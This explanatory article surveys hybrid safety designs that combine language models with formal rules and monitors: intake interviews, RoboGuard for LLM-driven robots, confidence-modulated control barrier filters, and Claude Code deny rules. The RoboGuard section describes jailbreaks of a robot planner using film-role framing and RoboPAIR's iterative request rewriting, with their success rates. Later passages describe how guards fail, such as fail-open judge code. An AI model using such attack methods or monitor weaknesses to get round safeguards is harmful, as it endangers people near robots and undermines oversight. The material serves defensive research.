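Language models can be better at recognising individual facts than at applying a long set of rules to them. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) therefore has a language model label the facts and a formal monitor check whether they meet requirements about their order in time. The models labelled the facts accurately, but when they had to check the order requirements themselves, neither more precise wording nor an added temporal-logic formula reliably helped.

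Handschuh and colleagues tested a similar division in simulated intake interviews with 4 to 96 questions. A model judged each answer, and written rules determined the next question and the outcome. This hybrid was right in all 770 runs. When a model applied the same rules by itself, it was right in 39 of 60 interviews with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. Of its 50 errors, 45 were unsafe.

A hybrid isn't always better than a model alone. In a test of telephone triage, the hybrid was right in 243 of 280 runs and a model alone was right in 274. The hybrid's errors came from a single problem in how its judge model assessed answers. The team used the recorded verdicts to find and correct it, after which the hybrid was right in 278 runs.

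When a rule depends on several facts labeled by a learned model, the model's errors add up. Suppose a refund requires five facts to be true, and the model mislabels each one 2% of the time, independently. A mistake about any of the five blocks a proper refund, so 9.6% of proper refunds are blocked even though the code applies the rule perfectly. If exactly one fact is false, the refund wrongly goes through only when the model gets that fact wrong and the other four right, which happens about 1.8% of the time.

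### RoboGuard writes constraints for a robot

The policy compiler NOMOS drafts its rules once, so people can test them before use. But a mobile robot may need new rules whenever its surroundings change, because "do not harm anyone" forbids different movements in an empty corridor and in a crowded one. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which writes such rules while the robot works.

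An engineer gives RoboGuard general safety rules in plain language and a list of the robot's commands. The rules in the main tests were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay out of hazardous areas. The robot supplies a map of the places it can reach and the people and objects near them. A language model then reasons step by step about how each rule applies to that map. The model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't manipulate it directly.

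If the map shows a person beside the region `sidewalk_2`, for example, the model might write

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{sidewalk\_2})$$

which means that the robot must never go there. A rule against obstructing a doorway $d$ could instead become

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{goto}(d)\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(d)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", so the robot may enter the doorway but can't stay there. RoboGuard joins all these constraints into one formula, $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, which a plan must satisfy in full.

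The remaining steps use ordinary code. It turns the formula into an automaton, which changes state with each action in the proposed plan. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$. Ravichandran and colleagues say the correction follows the original plan as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns either the whole plan or the safety formula.

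The main tests used a planner based on GPT-4o and seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. Each kind had ten phrasings, and the team tried each one in three simulated environments, for 210 trials per attack. The strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that repeatedly rewrites a request to get past a robot's defences.

| | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
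|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans, plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe plans, request presented as a film role | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Unsafe plans, RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Unsafe plans, RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |
| Safe tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR attacks succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when RoboGuard was on. This is good evidence that RoboGuard stops these attacks. The evidence on how often it wrongly blocks safe tasks is weaker, because the main tests had only ten safe tasks, most of them as simple as counting chairs.

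Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposes, but the formula can be wrong. The remaining failures came from constraints that the language model omitted or got wrong, sometimes because the right constraint depended on recognising that a tool such as a hammer could be a weapon. When the team turned off the language model's step-by-step reasoning, the share of unsafe plans in the office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, even though the proof still held. The map can also be wrong or incomplete. In one real test, RoboGuard generated no constraint to protect a person until the robot had found them and added them to the map.

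### Confidence that sets a filter's caution

A fixed safety filter can slow an agent down where it performs well and give it too little room where it doesn't. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, adjusted the filter during the run, in preliminary tests on a simulated racing car. Their filter is a control barrier function with the condition

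$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-\gamma)\,h_t$$

Here $h$ is the clearance from the track's edge that the car could keep by starting the best of three emergency stops. If $h$ is 40 cm, the car may lose up to 22 cm of it in one step when $\gamma=0.55$, but only 3.2 cm when $\gamma=0.08$.

The driving policy learned on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, and a separate neural network learned to reconstruct the sensor readings from those tracks. When the network reconstructs a new reading badly, the scene is probably unfamiliar, so the confidence score falls. The value of $\gamma$ moves towards 0.08 when confidence falls and towards 0.55 when it is high.

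Each method drove 60 laps on tracks with sharper corners, first with the grip that the filter assumed and then with much less grip, which the filter was not told about:

| | Crashes, expected grip | Lap time, expected grip | Crashes, low grip | Lap time, low grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always cautious, $\gamma=0.08$ | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive, $\gamma=0.55$ | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
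| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The always-cautious filter was just as safe, so adjusting the caution only made laps 0.5 to 1.2 seconds faster. As long as the filter's model of the car is correct, every setting is safe and a wrong confidence score can only make the car slower. Once the model is wrong, the method helps only if confidence is low in the dangerous places. The network that measures confidence can't detect grip. The method worked here because the corners where low grip was dangerous also looked unfamiliar. Ice on a familiar bend might leave confidence high and the filter permissive.

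### Which part has the final decision

Some actions should be blocked regardless of a classifier's output. In Claude Code, an organisation can put a deny rule in its centrally managed settings, and the rule always blocks matching actions before they reach the classifier. Neither the user nor the classifier can override it. An organisation can also add hard prohibitions in ordinary language, like the built-in one against leaking data, which the classifier applies. These prohibitions cover more actions than a deny rule, but the classifier misses some violations.

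A written rule that relies on a learned model can fail when the model supplies a wrong fact. The ban on emailing personal information, for example, fails whenever the model misses such text. The code that connects the rule to the model can also cause failures. Handschuh and colleagues describe one hackathon system that recorded a "yes" when its judge model was unreachable, and another that treated an unreadable reply as "clean". Claude Code instead denies an action when its classifier returns no usable verdict.

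For many tool calls, designers can preserve the guarantees of hand-written rules by letting a learned filter add blocks but never remove them. This doesn't work for a moving machine, where refusing an action can itself be dangerous. If the learned filter could block actions after a hand-written shield had approved them, it might reject braking when only braking would prevent a crash, and the shield's proof would no longer hold. The shield therefore has to check the learned filter's output last and be able to replace it.
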